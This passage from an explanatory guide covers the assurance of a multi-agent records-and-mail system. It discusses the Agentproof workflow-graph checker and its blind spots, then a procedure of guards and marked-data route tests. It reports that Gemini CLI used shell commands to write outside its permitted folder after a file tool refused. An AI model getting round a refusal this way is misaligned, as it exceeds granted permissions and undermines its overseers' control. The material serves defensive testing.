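Developers can also analyse the planned order of an agent system's steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this order as a graph from four frameworks, including LangGraph and AutoGen. Each point in the graph is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review, and each arrow leads to a step that may come next.

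The most useful check for the company is optional. It removes every human review from the graph and tests whether any path still leads from the start to a sensitive tool. If none does, this proves that every path to that tool in the extracted graph, including paths no test has run, passes through a human review. The checker's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 steps. The default check is much weaker because it tests only whether the graph contains a human review anywhere.

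Agentproof can also check rules about order. One type of rule is meant to require a review after each draft, but as Xavier and colleagues define it, the tool reports a violation only if a second draft comes before the review. A workflow that writes one draft and finishes without a review would pass.

The proof also depends on the extracted graph being accurate. In LangGraph, the tool recognises a human review by looking for "human" in the step's name, so a model call named "human_style_summary" could count as one. If the system adds steps or agents while running, someone has to repeat the analysis.

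The biggest limitation for the company's policy is that the graph's arrows show the order of steps, not the movement of data. The graph has no arrow for the shared folder, so Agentproof would not detect a leak through it. Agentproof also cannot determine whether a reviewer read the text before approving it.

Its tests covered 18 small workflows that Xavier and colleagues wrote themselves. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way forward, and ten had no human review. They included defects on purpose, so these numbers do not measure how common such problems are in real systems.

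### An assurance procedure for the records-and-mail team

The company can combine these methods into a procedure that it repeats throughout the system's life:

1. State the policy precisely. For example, nothing that depends on a customer file may reach the mail agent, except the number of a standard letter or text that a manager has approved.
2. List the objects and routes. The list starts with the operations that each agent's sandbox offers. A shared resource matrix then adds indirect routes, such as the nightly index that copies from the folder into the memory store. The guard's own settings, logs and keys also belong on the list.
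3. Place the checks. The team needs at least the six on the routes into the mail agent. They run outside the agents' containers, in a program that also holds the email password.
4. Refuse everything else by default, including unlisted tools and destinations. If the guard stops, nothing passes.
5. Test every route with marked, harmless data.
6. Repeat the procedure after every change.

For the tests, the company creates a file for an invented customer, containing a complaint that could not occur by chance, such as a green piano delivered to a lighthouse. The company first tests each route in a separate copy of the system with the check turned off, to confirm that the complaint reaches the mail agent. Otherwise, a broken connection could look like a successful refusal. The company then turns the check on and repeats the test.

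| Route | Test with the invented complaint | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Message from the records agent | Send the complaint to the mail agent | The guard blocks it |
| Message through the planner | Send the complaint to the planner, which forwards it | The guard blocks the second message |
| Shared folder | Save a summary under an ordinary file name | The mail agent cannot open it |
| Memory store | Save a note, and separately run the nightly index | The mail agent's search returns neither |
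| Ticket tool | Write the complaint in a ticket | The mail agent receives the ticket without that text |
| Workflow state | Save the complaint as the result of a step | The mail agent learns only that the step has finished |
| Unlisted tool | Try to pass the complaint through a tool nobody has approved | The system refuses the call |
| The guard itself | Try to change its rules, edit its log and send a message under the planner's name | All three attempts fail |

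A script, rather than a language model, should make these attempts. *Ring-0 by Default* used this method to find out what the software blocked regardless of the model's behavior. In scripted runs, a shell command could reach an internal server under all three coding agents. Claude Code never tried this in five runs with a live model, so a live test alone would have missed the gap.

Live runs are still useful for finding routes that nobody listed. In all five live runs of Gemini CLI, the agent used a shell command to write a file outside the permitted folder, in four of them after the file tool had refused to do so. But a few clean runs are weak evidence that there is no leak. Five runs without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate of up to 43 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 380 clean runs.

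Marked text can't reveal a leak of a single bit, such as a ticket status that depends on whether a customer has complained. To find such leaks, the company runs the same script twice, changing only whether the invented file contains a complaint. It then compares everything the mail agent receives, including statuses, error messages and times. Any difference beyond the permitted letter number points to a route without an adequate check.

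The tests need to be repeated after changes such as a new tool, a new permission or a framework update. Suppose the company gives all three agents a shared calendar. The system blocks the calendar until someone adds it to the list, and the path test then shows a new route from the records agent through the calendar to the mail agent. The company adds a check on the mail agent's calendar reads and tests it with the invented complaint. It also repeats the older tests, because the ability to attach files to calendar entries may have opened a second route into the shared folder.
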